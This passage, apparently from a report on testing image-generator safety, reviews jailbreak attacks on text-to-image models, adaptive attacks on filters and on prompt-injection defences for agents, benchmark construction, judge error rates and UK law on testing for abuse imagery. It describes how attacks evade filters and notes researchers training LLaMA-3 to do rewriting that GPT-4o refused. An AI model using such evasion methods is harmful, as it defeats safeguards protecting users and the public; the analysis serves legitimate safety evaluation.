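MMA-Diffusion was by far the strongest attack against the keyword filter but one of the weakest in JailbreakDiffBench. The two benchmarks use different prompts, judges and filters, but the main reason for the gap is probably that MMA-Diffusion produces nonsense text, which contains few of the words on a keyword list but is easy for a language model to recognise. An attack therefore has no single success rate that applies across filters and benchmarks.

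Jin and colleagues write that people often did not confirm the pictures as harmful, but in their figures the rate after human checking was never more than half a percentage point below the GPT-4o judge's. It was also never higher, so people may have rechecked only the pictures that GPT-4o had flagged. If so, both rates leave out any harmful pictures it missed. The benchmark is also too small to rank the generators, since SneakyPrompt's rates of 7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 8.25% on FLUX.1 [dev] differ by only five requests.

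The benchmark also tests filters separately. The next table shows how many prompts some of the prompt filters caught. The disguised prompts come from an existing MMA-Diffusion collection that is mainly sexual, so it is fairest to compare them with plain sexual prompts.

| Prompt filter | Plain sexual prompts | Disguised prompts | Disguised, non-words removed | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
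| Word list | 30.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 1.6% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 75.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 2.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 69.7% | 70.7% | 69.5% | 0.1% |
| Google moderation | 71.4% | 83.5% | 76.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 98.5% | 87.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 99.1% | 87.5% | 54.8% |

Only the word list did worse on the disguised prompts than on the plain ones. The small DistilBERT classifier caught nearly all the disguised prompts but only 23% of plain prompts about illegal activities. GPT-4o's high recall is less impressive because it also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts.

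Among the image filters, GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones. MultiHeaded caught 53.5%, LlavaGuard 44.9% and OpenAI's moderation service 4.0%. LlavaGuard took 12.6 seconds per picture, compared with 0.2 for MultiHeaded.

### Attackers who know the defence

The disguised prompts came from a fixed collection based on one attack, and nobody had adapted them to the filters in the table. Jin and colleagues take the results as evidence of strong resistance to jailbreaks, but an attacker who noticed that nonsense text fails against DistilBERT would try something else. A test with a fixed set of attacks, known as a static test, leaves out this second attempt. It also favours defences that have learned the quirks of known attacks, such as odd characters.

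*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on language-model agents, which can be misled by instructions hidden in the material they read. Attacks on several defences rarely succeeded on a static benchmark, but succeeded up to 50% of the time once they were optimised against those defences. The paper ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen from ones where the model was vulnerable, and reported the strongest attack against each defence. The 50% is therefore a poor estimate of how often such attacks would succeed in use, but it does show that a defence can score well on a static benchmark and still have a serious weakness.

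Some developers of image safeguards now attack their own work. Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider, their detector based on the prompt's summary vector, against an attacker with full knowledge of it. They started with prompts that produced unsafe pictures 87.22% of the time on an unprotected model and 0.46% of the time with SafeGuider. They then tried to alter the summary vector so that harmful prompts would score as safe. Their highest success rate was 1.84%, four times the rate with the original prompts but still very low. Because they used few prompts, the increase probably represents about three more successes.

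*PromptSafe* (2025) tests its own defence, which estimates how harmful a prompt is and adjusts the level of protection to match. The defence resisted 200 prompts from two existing attacks. When the researchers attacked the estimate directly, however, it rated harmful prompts as less harmful and harmless prompts as more harmful. An attack on the training of the protective component also clearly weakened it.

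In these tests, the people trying to break the defence are the same people who hope to publish it. A failed attack may only mean that they stopped too soon, though a successful one does prove that a weakness exists. Tests by outsiders who would gain from breaking the defence would be more convincing.

Assuming that an attacker has full knowledge of the system is arguably unrealistic for a hosted service, so a company could reasonably give more weight to tests in which the attacker sees only pictures and refusals. Attackers can still learn from refusals, however, so developers should report both kinds of test and the number of attempts allowed.

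### Harm without an attacker

People can also get a harmful picture without trying to. Google's Adversarial Nibbler project asked volunteers to find harmless-looking prompts that lead to unsafe pictures. *ART* automates the search, partly because human testers are expensive and difficult to protect from what they see. One model writes prompts, and another suggests revisions based on the resulting pictures.

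Four text classifiers discarded any prompt that looked unsafe. The researchers generated five pictures from each remaining prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of six image detectors flagged any of them. Across all prompts, including the discarded ones, the success rate was 56.25% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.87% for version 2.1 and 63.31% for SDXL. None of the models had added filters or concept erasure. Captions of everyday photographs, tested in the same way on version 1.5, had a success rate of 6.27%.

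Each prompt produces five pictures, and six detectors check each picture, so every prompt has 30 chances of a false alarm. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, more than two thirds of the flags came from Q16, a broad classifier trained on moral ratings, and a fine-tuned version of it. Q16 alone flagged about 21% of the pictures, while the Stable Diffusion checker, which looks only for sexual content, flagged about 2%. The rates per picture are much lower than the headline figures. If all the accepted prompts carried the same risk, roughly 19% of ART's pictures would be flagged, compared with 1.3% of those from the captions.

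ART's prompts are also unusual because the system revises them to bring the pictures closer to a harmful theme. They show that a prompt can pass four text classifiers and still lead to a disturbing picture. The caption result is a better guide to how often this happens to users who aren't trying to get harmful pictures. In smaller case studies, ART also obtained unsafe pictures from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, despite their filters.

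Similar failures have occurred in newer commercial systems. In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard reported that a simple, innocent-looking prompt made ChatGPT generate gory and sexualised pictures. OpenAI added safeguards in response, but Mindgard said small changes to the prompt could still defeat them. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that the same technique worked on Grok. Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it, though Mindgard said the technique can take several attempts. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request for comment, but its terms of service warn that output may be sexual or violent.

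## How a safety benchmark is built

Axios could not reproduce the Grok failure that Mindgard had described, but a few tries by each can't show how often it happens. To estimate how often a model fails, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with fixed rules for generating and judging the pictures. Its makers choose categories of harm, collect and check prompts, generate and judge pictures, and compute a score. Every step involves choices, so two careful teams can get very different unsafe rates for the same model.

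### Collecting prompts

Where a team can find prompts depends largely on the categories it chooses. Many of the requests for nudity and gore that people have typed into image generators are public. When Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt, they found far fewer prompts about illegal activities, so they had to produce their own.

I2P's 4,703 prompts come from the image gallery Lexica. Real users wrote them, which is the set's main strength. But those users were writing for an early version of Stable Diffusion, and the wording that worked well there may have little effect on a newer model.

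Qu, Shen and colleagues drew on three sources of prompts for *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023). According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a later study that reuses the prompts, the team searched Lexica for 66 keywords drawn from company policies, academic research, moderation tools and anti-hate organisations, and kept 404 different prompts. Another 500 came from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for racist and toxic posts, where they looked for toxic sentences structured like picture captions. They made the last 30 by inserting unsafe phrases into one fixed sentence. The 4chan posts weren't written as prompts, so they test how a model responds to hateful language more than how it handles requests its users are likely to make.

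Li and colleagues note in their T2ISafety paper that HEIM, a general benchmark for image generators, uses I2P to measure toxicity. Any weakness in I2P's prompts therefore affects HEIM's toxicity scores too.

Adversarial Nibbler relied on volunteers from the public. A large and varied group will probably think of cases that a small research team would miss. But because the volunteers were searching for failures, the ones they found can't show how often an ordinary prompt goes wrong.

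Li and colleagues drew on large public collections of prompts, including DiffusionDB and JourneyDB. Zhang and colleagues took prompts for pornography, violence and disturbing content from I2P and two benchmarks for video generators. For copyright, they gathered pictures of 143 Disney characters, 60 Pokémon and 200 company logos, and had a language model write roughly five prompts for each. For illegal activities, the language model listed objects associated with each crime and combined them at random.

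The resulting 1,015 cartoon prompts cover only 203 characters, so the number of prompts can overstate how much independent evidence the benchmark provides. For example, a generator trained without images of Pokémon would fail to draw them for about 300 prompts. Its risk score would drop accordingly, but the testers would have learned only one fact about it.

### Checking and rewriting them

Raw prompts contain duplicates, nonsense and requests filed under the wrong category. To build T2ISafety, Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates by comparing sentence vectors, deleted meaningless text by pattern matching, and had several language models vote on each prompt's category. About 70,000 prompts remained, including some the team used to generate training pictures for its judge. Zhang and colleagues used 424 T2ISafety prompts to compare benchmarks on the kinds of harm they share.

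T2I-RiskyPrompt has a six-stage pipeline:

1. Collection produced 12,251 prompts.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each one to make its meaning clear and its style consistent.
3. A program discarded any prompt whose CLIP similarity to another was above 0.8.
4. GPT-4o assigned categories, and people checked them.
5. Two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, made four pictures per prompt, and people removed the prompts whose pictures did not show the intended harm.
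6. People recorded which visible elements made the remaining pictures risky.

The pipeline left 6,432 prompts, a little over half of the original number. In the second stage, GPT-4o refused to rewrite the pornographic prompts, so the team trained LLaMA-3, an open-weight language model, to rewrite them instead, using GPT-4o's rewrites from other categories as training data.

Rewriting made the prompts much more like ordinary English. Zhang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which describes how well a language model can predict a text. T2I-RiskyPrompt has a perplexity of 86, which means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of one) as if it were choosing among 86 equally likely options. Perplexity is 2,587 for I2P and 2,613 for T2ISafety.

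Clear prompts are also easy to filter. Zhang and colleagues built keyword lists from the finished prompts, which matched 92.9% of them. For drug crimes and for bloody content, a single keyword was enough to match about 90%. The lists included every logo and cartoon character in the benchmark, which gave them an unfair advantage, but the result still suggests that T2I-RiskyPrompt is a much better test of image generators than of prompt filters.

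### How often the prompts work

A prompt is of little use for testing a safeguard if it never produces a harmful picture even without one. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared benchmarks by prompt effectiveness, the share of generated pictures that a classifier flags as risky. They made one picture per prompt with each of eight open-weight models, using only prompts about pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities. They used LAION's detector to classify the pictures from pornography prompts and Q16 to classify the rest.

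The table gives their overall results, along with averages for three groups of models calculated from their figures. The "four others" are Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL, PixArt and Janus-Pro.

| | Prompts used | Effectiveness, all eight models | Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX | CogView4 and HiDream | Four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 3,270 | 0.320 | 0.276 | 0.241 | 0.383 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 434 | 0.455 | 0.384 | 0.350 | 0.543 |
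| T2ISafety | 424 | 0.512 | 0.468 | 0.505 | 0.538 |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 3,484 | 0.741 | 0.772 | 0.766 | 0.713 |

The 434 prompts for Unsafe Diffusion are presumably the 404 from Lexica plus the 30 built from a template, so its score would leave out the 4chan posts.

By this measure, T2I-RiskyPrompt is more than twice as effective as I2P. Zhang and colleagues argue that prompts in the older sets produce risky pictures mainly through vague wording and chance, which makes them unreliable for testing. That criticism is fair when testing whether a safeguard stops someone who asks for a harmful picture, but I2P is closer to what happens when people get one by accident from a vague request. This difference probably explains SLD's uneven results for pornography on the two sets.

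### Prompts chosen because they worked

If testers in the fifth stage of the pipeline keep only the prompts that worked on two chosen models, the set will look effective whatever its quality. It may also make those two models seem less safe, relative to others, than they are.

Keeping only the prompts that produce risky pictures in testing raises a set's effectiveness. Suppose that half of a set's prompts produce a risky picture 60% of the time and the other half 4% of the time, so that its effectiveness is the average, 0.32, the same as I2P's. Testers make four pictures per prompt and keep each prompt that produces at least one risky picture. About 97% of the first half and 15% of the second are kept, and effectiveness rises to about 0.52 without any change to the prompts' wording. T2I-RiskyPrompt, which includes some prompts from I2P, went through selection and I2P did not, which explains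 part of its lead over I2P.

Another, smaller problem is that Zhang and colleagues reused a random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. They selected prompts with seeds 666 and 2024, then measured effectiveness with seed 666 again. If the other settings were the same, the scores for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX come partly from pictures that people had already judged risky.

The evidence gives less support to the second half of the objection, that the benchmark is biased against the two models used in the selection, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. These models produced fewer risky pictures than the four others on the three older sets and more on T2I-RiskyPrompt, but scores rose about as much for CogView4 and HiDream, which played no part in the selection. From I2P to T2I-RiskyPrompt, the selection models gained 0.50, while CogView4 and HiDream gained 0.53. From T2ISafety to T2I-RiskyPrompt,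 the selection models gained slightly more (0.30 against 0.26), so a small bias against them is possible.

The four models probably all follow clear instructions well, and the pipeline favours clear instructions twice, by rewriting the prompts and by keeping those that capable models could carry out. This affects which generators appear riskiest. Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks riskier than HiDream on I2P (0.336 against 0.224) but safer on T2I-RiskyPrompt (0.690 against 0.765). Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models carry greater risks, which is broadly true on their prompts, but these I2P scores do not support it.

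Selecting prompts by their results can also leave gaps in a benchmark that don't show up in its scores. If a prompt fails on both models chosen for T2I-RiskyPrompt but would have worked on a third, the testers leave it out, so the benchmark misses weaknesses peculiar to the third model. Unsafe Diffusion has the same problem because it kept the 500 4chan posts that best matched the pictures generated from them. A team could reduce the problem by selecting prompts on one group of models and reporting scores only for another.

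### Generating the pictures

The number of pictures per prompt affects a benchmark's score just as it affects an attack success rate. If one unsafe picture is enough to count a prompt as unsafe, a prompt with a 30% chance of producing an unsafe picture each time will be counted as unsafe 30% of the time with one picture, 51% with two and 97% with ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). Zhang and colleagues use one picture per prompt to measure effectiveness but two to compare models and safeguards, so the two kinds of score are not comparable, even for the same model and prompts.

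Converting the unsafe rate per picture into the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe picture over several tries requires knowing how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose two benchmarks both have an unsafe rate of 30% per picture. In one, every prompt fails 30% of the time, so about 97% of prompts produce at least one unsafe picture in ten tries. In the other, three prompts in ten fail every time and the rest never do, so the share stays at 30% however many tries each prompt gets. Publishing the result for each picture would let readers calculate either score.

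Both rules are valid. The rate per picture measures what someone gets from a single request, while the rate over ten tries is closer to what a persistent user gets by retrying until an unsafe picture gets through. But more tries also mean more chances for a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures will flag at least one in a set of ten harmless pictures about 40% of the time, so a perfectly safe model could appear to fail on two prompts in five.

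### People as judges

Most researchers treat human judgement as the standard, but collecting it takes a lot of work. For T2ISafety, a team of ten labelled 68,000 generated and real pictures. Two annotators judged each picture and a third joined when they disagreed, so the team made at least 136,000 judgements. The work can also be distressing. Zhang and colleagues accepted only healthy adult volunteers, told them what they might see, gave them ten minutes' rest after every half hour and let them withdraw at any time.

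Labels usually come from a small and rather similar group of people. Both annotators for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* had at least a master's degree in computer science or a related field. They labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.786. Like the Fleiss' kappa that measured agreement among the eight raters in an earlier study, this number corrects for agreement by luck:

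$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The correction can be large. The same two people agreed on 89.6% of pictures when they looked for visual damage and on 95.6% when they answered a question about gender, but the kappas were much closer, at 0.719 and 0.776. Working backwards, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 63% on the first question and 80% on the second.

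### Programs as judges

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* used the 400 human labels to choose an automatic judge. The Stable Diffusion checker matched these labels on 59.0% of the pictures, the classifier from Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%.

This is a surprisingly good result for OpenAI's service, which missed about 70% of the sexual pictures in the comparison by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because raw agreement depends on how many of the pictures are safe. If 320 of the 400 pictures were safe, a judge that labeled every picture safe would match the human labels 80% of the time while missing every unsafe picture. Reporting recall and the false positive rate for each category would be far more useful than a single percentage.

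The choice of judge can greatly change the result. Pictures that the model Bagel made from the template prompts had an average unsafe score of 0.473 with OpenAI's service and 0.620 with the classifier from Unsafe Diffusion. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports that its main finding, that image generators built into language models are less safe than diffusion models, holds with either judge. This is true on average, but with the Unsafe Diffusion classifier, two of the five language-model generators had slightly lower unsafe scores than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on the template prompts, so the finding is less uniform than the paper suggests.

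Zhang and colleagues tested fixed classifiers and vision-language judges on pictures from their benchmark. They gave each vision-language model two kinds of instruction: the definition of the category and the list of risky elements people had recorded for the prompt. The table shows the percentage each judge got right for four of the 14 subcategories and on average over all 14. Qwen 3B and Qwen 7B are vision-language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

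| Judge | Explicit pornography | Blood | Illegal trade | Logos | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 97.8 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 0.3 | 17.1 |
| Q16 | 10.5 | 88.5 | 21.4 | 0.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 3B, category definition | 97.4 | 91.9 | 2.4 | 63.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen 3B, recorded elements | 95.2 | 91.6 | 86.0 | 95.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 7B, category definition | 91.4 | 88.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 7B, recorded elements | 60.4 | 83.1 | 65.7 | 89.8 | 76.5 |

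Each fixed classifier detects the kind of harm it was designed for well and other kinds badly, so the effectiveness comparison needed two. Even together, they miss most pictures of illegal trade, so the comparison probably understates how often prompts for such pictures succeed.

The vision-language judges have broader knowledge but need a description of what to look for. A definition of illegal trade doesn't explain what it looks like, and Qwen 3B recognised almost none of it until it received the recorded elements. A team can't assume that a judge works because a similar one does. Adding the recorded elements made Qwen 7B much worse at recognising pornography, and the larger model did worse than the smaller one overall.

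These percentages almost certainly cover only risky pictures, since a detector that flags almost nothing scores 0.3% on logos. They therefore measure recall, not how often a judge raises a false alarm. The missing false-alarm rate matters most for the method with recorded elements, which asks a model whether a picture contains a particular thing. That is a leading question, and a judge that tended to answer "yes" would score very well on a test where "yes" is always right.

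### Computing and correcting the score

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the team still has to decide how to average the results. Suppose a benchmark has 900 prompts about blood and 100 about theft, and a model produces unsafe pictures for 90% of the blood prompts and 10% of the theft prompts. The unsafe rate is 82% if every prompt counts equally and 50% if every category does. T2I-RiskyPrompt has more than 800 prompts in some subcategories and fewer than 300 in several others, so the choice matters there.

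A judge's errors distort unsafe rates in the same way as attack success rates. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05. A model with a true unsafe rate of 20% will have a measured rate of

$$0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.16$$

or 16%. A safer model with a true rate of 10% will come out at 0.06 + 0.045, or 10.5%. The judge's mistakes make the first model look safer than it is and the second look slightly less safe. A safeguard that really halved the unsafe rate would appear to have cut it by only a third.

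If *m* is the measured rate, *R* the judge's recall and *F* its false positive rate, the true rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{m - F}{R - F}$$

For the first model this gives (0.16 − 0.05)/0.55 = 0.20, and for the second (0.105 − 0.05)/0.55 = 0.10. The formula works on rates per picture, so it can't be applied directly to a score that counts a prompt as unsafe if any of several pictures is unsafe.

The correction is accurate only if the judge's two error rates are. If a team measured recall on 80 unsafe pictures, a result of 0.6 would have a margin of error of about 0.11. The first model's true rate would be 24% with a recall of 0.5 and 17% with a recall of 0.7. The correction also multiplies any error in the measured rate by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. A measured rate of 4% would give a negative corrected rate, a sign that the judge raises fewer false alarms on these pictures than on those used to validate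 it. A safeguard can cause this by changing what the pictures look like, which is one reason to measure the judge's errors separately for each system, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

The number of prompts also limits precision. With one picture per prompt, an unsafe rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for 424 prompts and under 2 points for 3,484. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, and five requests for the same cartoon character are not independent.

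### Images that testers may not create

These methods can't be used for child sexual abuse material. In the UK it is illegal to make or possess such images even if they are entirely computer-generated, so a tester who got a model to produce one would have committed a crime. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that developers and child protection organisations can't test models directly and that most companies rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

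One indirect method is to test a harmless combination, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses. A developer can also measure separately how readily a model draws children and how readily it draws naked adults, assuming that a model that can do both may be able to combine them. Testing a prompt filter with the generator switched off creates no pictures, but it doesn't show what the model would draw if a prompt got through.

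Detecting the material is similarly difficult. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends perceptual hashes and classifiers. Perceptual hashes stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so they can match altered copies of known abuse images. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) offers a hash list specifically for AI-generated material. A newly generated picture won't be on any list, so developers also need classifiers to detect it. OpenAI warns that its general moderation service is no substitute for these tools. The service's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so the judge that agreed best with people in the 400-picture test could flag such a picture only under a broader category.

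*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of building the specialised classifiers. A few organisations train them on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age, which requires no illegal training data. The combination misses abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit, and errors in its two parts add up. If each part recognised 90% of what it should and their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would catch only 81%.

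Buyers often can't find out which approach a product uses, let alone its error rates. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen material, and attribute the secrecy partly to this lack of competition. They want makers to publish error rates for photographs and generated images, and for different ages, genders and skin tones. Offenders could exploit published weaknesses, but François and colleagues argue that offenders find weaknesses anyway. Rando and colleagues made a similar argument about the hidden words in Stable Diffusion's checker.

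The other objection is that no lawful test set exists outside a few organisations. They propose a closed evaluation server to address this. A body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation would hold verified images, run developers' classifiers on them, and release only the scores. The idea seems sound, and the need for it is growing. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that large platforms in the UK will have to look for previously unseen abuse images in public posts from February 2027, if Parliament approves the rules. A closed server would test detectors, but it would not show whether an image generator can produce the material.

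### The UK's testing defence

In the UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office explained that existing law either prevented companies from testing what their models could produce or put them at serious legal risk if they did, so they could not tell when a safeguard had failed. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers the power to create a defence for authorised testers.

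That power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't make any test lawful by itself. Ministers must first write regulations, Parliament must approve them, and the Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. Ministers do not appear to have made the regulations yet. Until they do, a developer in the UK who generates an abuse image to check a safeguard can't rely on the testing defence.

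The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make breaking the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. AISI plans to help design rules that stop images from leaking, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

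The defence could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent. This matters to anyone checking whether a service still undresses people in photographs, as Grok did. Testers can use pictures of adult volunteers who consent to this, but they have no such option for children.

The scheme is voluntary. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, supports it but wants testing to be compulsory, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*. The charity has a good point, since the companies that volunteer are probably those already taking the problem seriously. But compulsory testing would probably require many more authorised testers, and AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. Testing before release also covers only the model as its developer made it. AISI expects offenders to keep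 misusing models after release, particularly open-weight ones that they run on their own computers.

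## What tests of current image generators show

Companies that sell image generation can test their whole service, including its filters, before they release a new version. Outside researchers test whatever they can access with a paid account or a download. The two groups' results can look contradictory. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts written to break its rules, about 1 in 100 led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through. In tests with FVH-Bench, the benchmark for functional visual harm, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused about 1 in 20 harmful requests and carried out nearly all the rest.

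### OpenAI's layered system

In OpenAI's system for ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A monitoring model trained to reason about intent then checks the text and any uploaded pictures together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can together produce an abusive edit. It also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

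The table gives the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, in percent. The last column excludes safe pictures and gives the share of the remaining outcomes that the safeguards blocked, calculated as blocked/(blocked + shown).

| | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe and shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 95 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 99 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 97 |
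| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 96 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 96 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 95 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 94 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 100 |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 78 |

The safeguards did worst in the wrongdoing category. One would expect this if the category includes forged documents and fraud, since those images may look ordinary.

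The last column assumes that every block was justified. "Blocked" only means that the user got no picture, so some of the blocked requests might have produced a harmless one. If one block in five was a mistake, the overall share stopped would fall from 95% to 94%, and the share for wrongdoing would fall from 78% to 74%.

Some categories are small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and a system with no failures in 39 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 7%. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts. If that is the number, the improvement from 2.07% for ChatGPT Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Sunburst is a drop from four failures to one.

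OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may contain errors, that the size of each category affects precision, and that the results apply only to this fixed set of prompts and the settings it tested. Because the prompts were designed to produce forbidden pictures, the rates don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI also found no statistically significant difference between versions 2.0 and 2.5 in the share of unsafe pictures shown, overall or in any category. Reliably detecting a real fall from 1.64% to 1.09% would take roughly 7,000 prompts for each version if the two versions' failures were unrelated.

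OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, when people were making about 4 billion images a week with its models, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). The new version can make short animations. Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports a new difficulty described in OpenAI's card for this version: an animation can break the rules through its movement or the order of its frames even if every frame is acceptable alone. OpenAI set some stricter limits for animations than for still images but acknowledges that such violations remain hard to detect.

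In a test of 3,077 difficult requests for still images, unsafe images got past the safeguards 1.72% of the time for Sunburst 2.6 and 2.14% for Flare, the faster model. The earlier Sunburst had a lower rate, 1.09%, but OpenAI found no significant overall difference when it compared the old and new versions directly, so the test itself has probably changed.

### What each check adds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) shows how much the checks overlap, which the 2.5 figures don't. OpenAI had the model draw pictures for a set of forbidden requests and had an automatic grader judge each picture ten times. It then determined which rule-breaking pictures each check would have caught. It did this for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws.

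| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the rule-breaking pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, 2.9% of the pictures (0.127 × 0.228) would get past both checks. In fact 3.9% did, so pictures that were hard for one check tended to be a little harder for the other. Even so, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image check missed, which supports using both.

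Despite its lower recall (87.5% against 96.1%), thinking mode would have let through almost the same share of violating pictures as the other mode. OpenAI had trained the model in thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so there were far fewer bad pictures to catch. Those that remained may also have been subtler, which would explain the lower recall.

The cards also cover biological risks. An expert on biological weapons found that a few of version 2.0's diagrams were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI therefore applies a special biological policy to inputs and outputs. It tested the monitor on 772 pictures of this kind and reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text systems, but it doesn't give the figures.

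Black Forest Labs discloses different information because it publishes weights for other people to run. It describes how it cleaned the training data and fine-tuned the model, and which filters it requires operators to use. It can't give a single failure rate for the finished service, because each operator builds a different one. In its cards, OpenAI compares its models only with each other. Comparing them with generators from Google, xAI or the Chinese companies requires sending the same prompts to all of them, and academic teams run the tests that do this.

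### Requests for harmful documents and diagrams

Zhu and colleagues gave 11 image generators the 669 prompts in FVH-Bench, which ask for things such as false records, imitation login pages and instructions for dangerous acts. Three AI models from different companies scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it realised the harmful purpose and on how usable it would be for that purpose. The automatic and human scores agreed closely on the 300 pictures that people also rated, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.94.

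| | Requests refused | Harmful purpose realised | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 5.38% | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 2.54% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 1.94% | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (xAI) | 1.05% | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Wan 2.7 Image (Alibaba) | 0.45% | 3.68 | 3.46 |
| Average of all 11 | 2.45% | 4.46 | 3.87 |

GPT Image 2 refused more often than any other generator tested, but it still refused only 36 of 669 requests. The images it did produce also served the harmful purpose best. The scores cover only images that were produced, so they should be read together with the refusal rate.

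False evidence got the lowest usability score of the five functions, 3.57, and material designed to persuade a particular audience got the highest, 4.09. A forged record can contain everything the prompt asked for and still have a flaw that would give it away. Five people also compared 100 pictures with text versions of the same content. They rated the pictures as more useful for harm in all five functions, with the widest gaps for false evidence and imitation screens.

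Zhu and colleagues note that they measured how useful the images appeared, not the harm they caused, and that their prompts don't reflect how often people make such requests. The low refusal rates are more striking because every prompt had a clear harmful objective.

Filters that check pictures did little better. The team tested five on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless pictures of the same types.

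| Detector | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, with the prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 checking each condition | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at the same rate, so its verdicts did not help distinguish them in this test. Llama Guard 4 caught nearly three times as many harmful pictures when it could also read the prompt. That helps the image generator's operator, who has the prompt, but not a social network where someone later posts the picture.

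The last row is the team's own method, which checks the conditions in their definition one at a time. Checking them separately also helped a smaller model, raising Qwen3-VL from 49.8% to 80.4%. This took an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one. The absence of false alarms is encouraging but weak evidence, since a method that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless pictures could still flag none in a sample of 200. The team wrote both the conditions and the definition of harm used in the test, so their method had an advantage over filters built for nudity and violence.

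### One report with three meanings of "safe"

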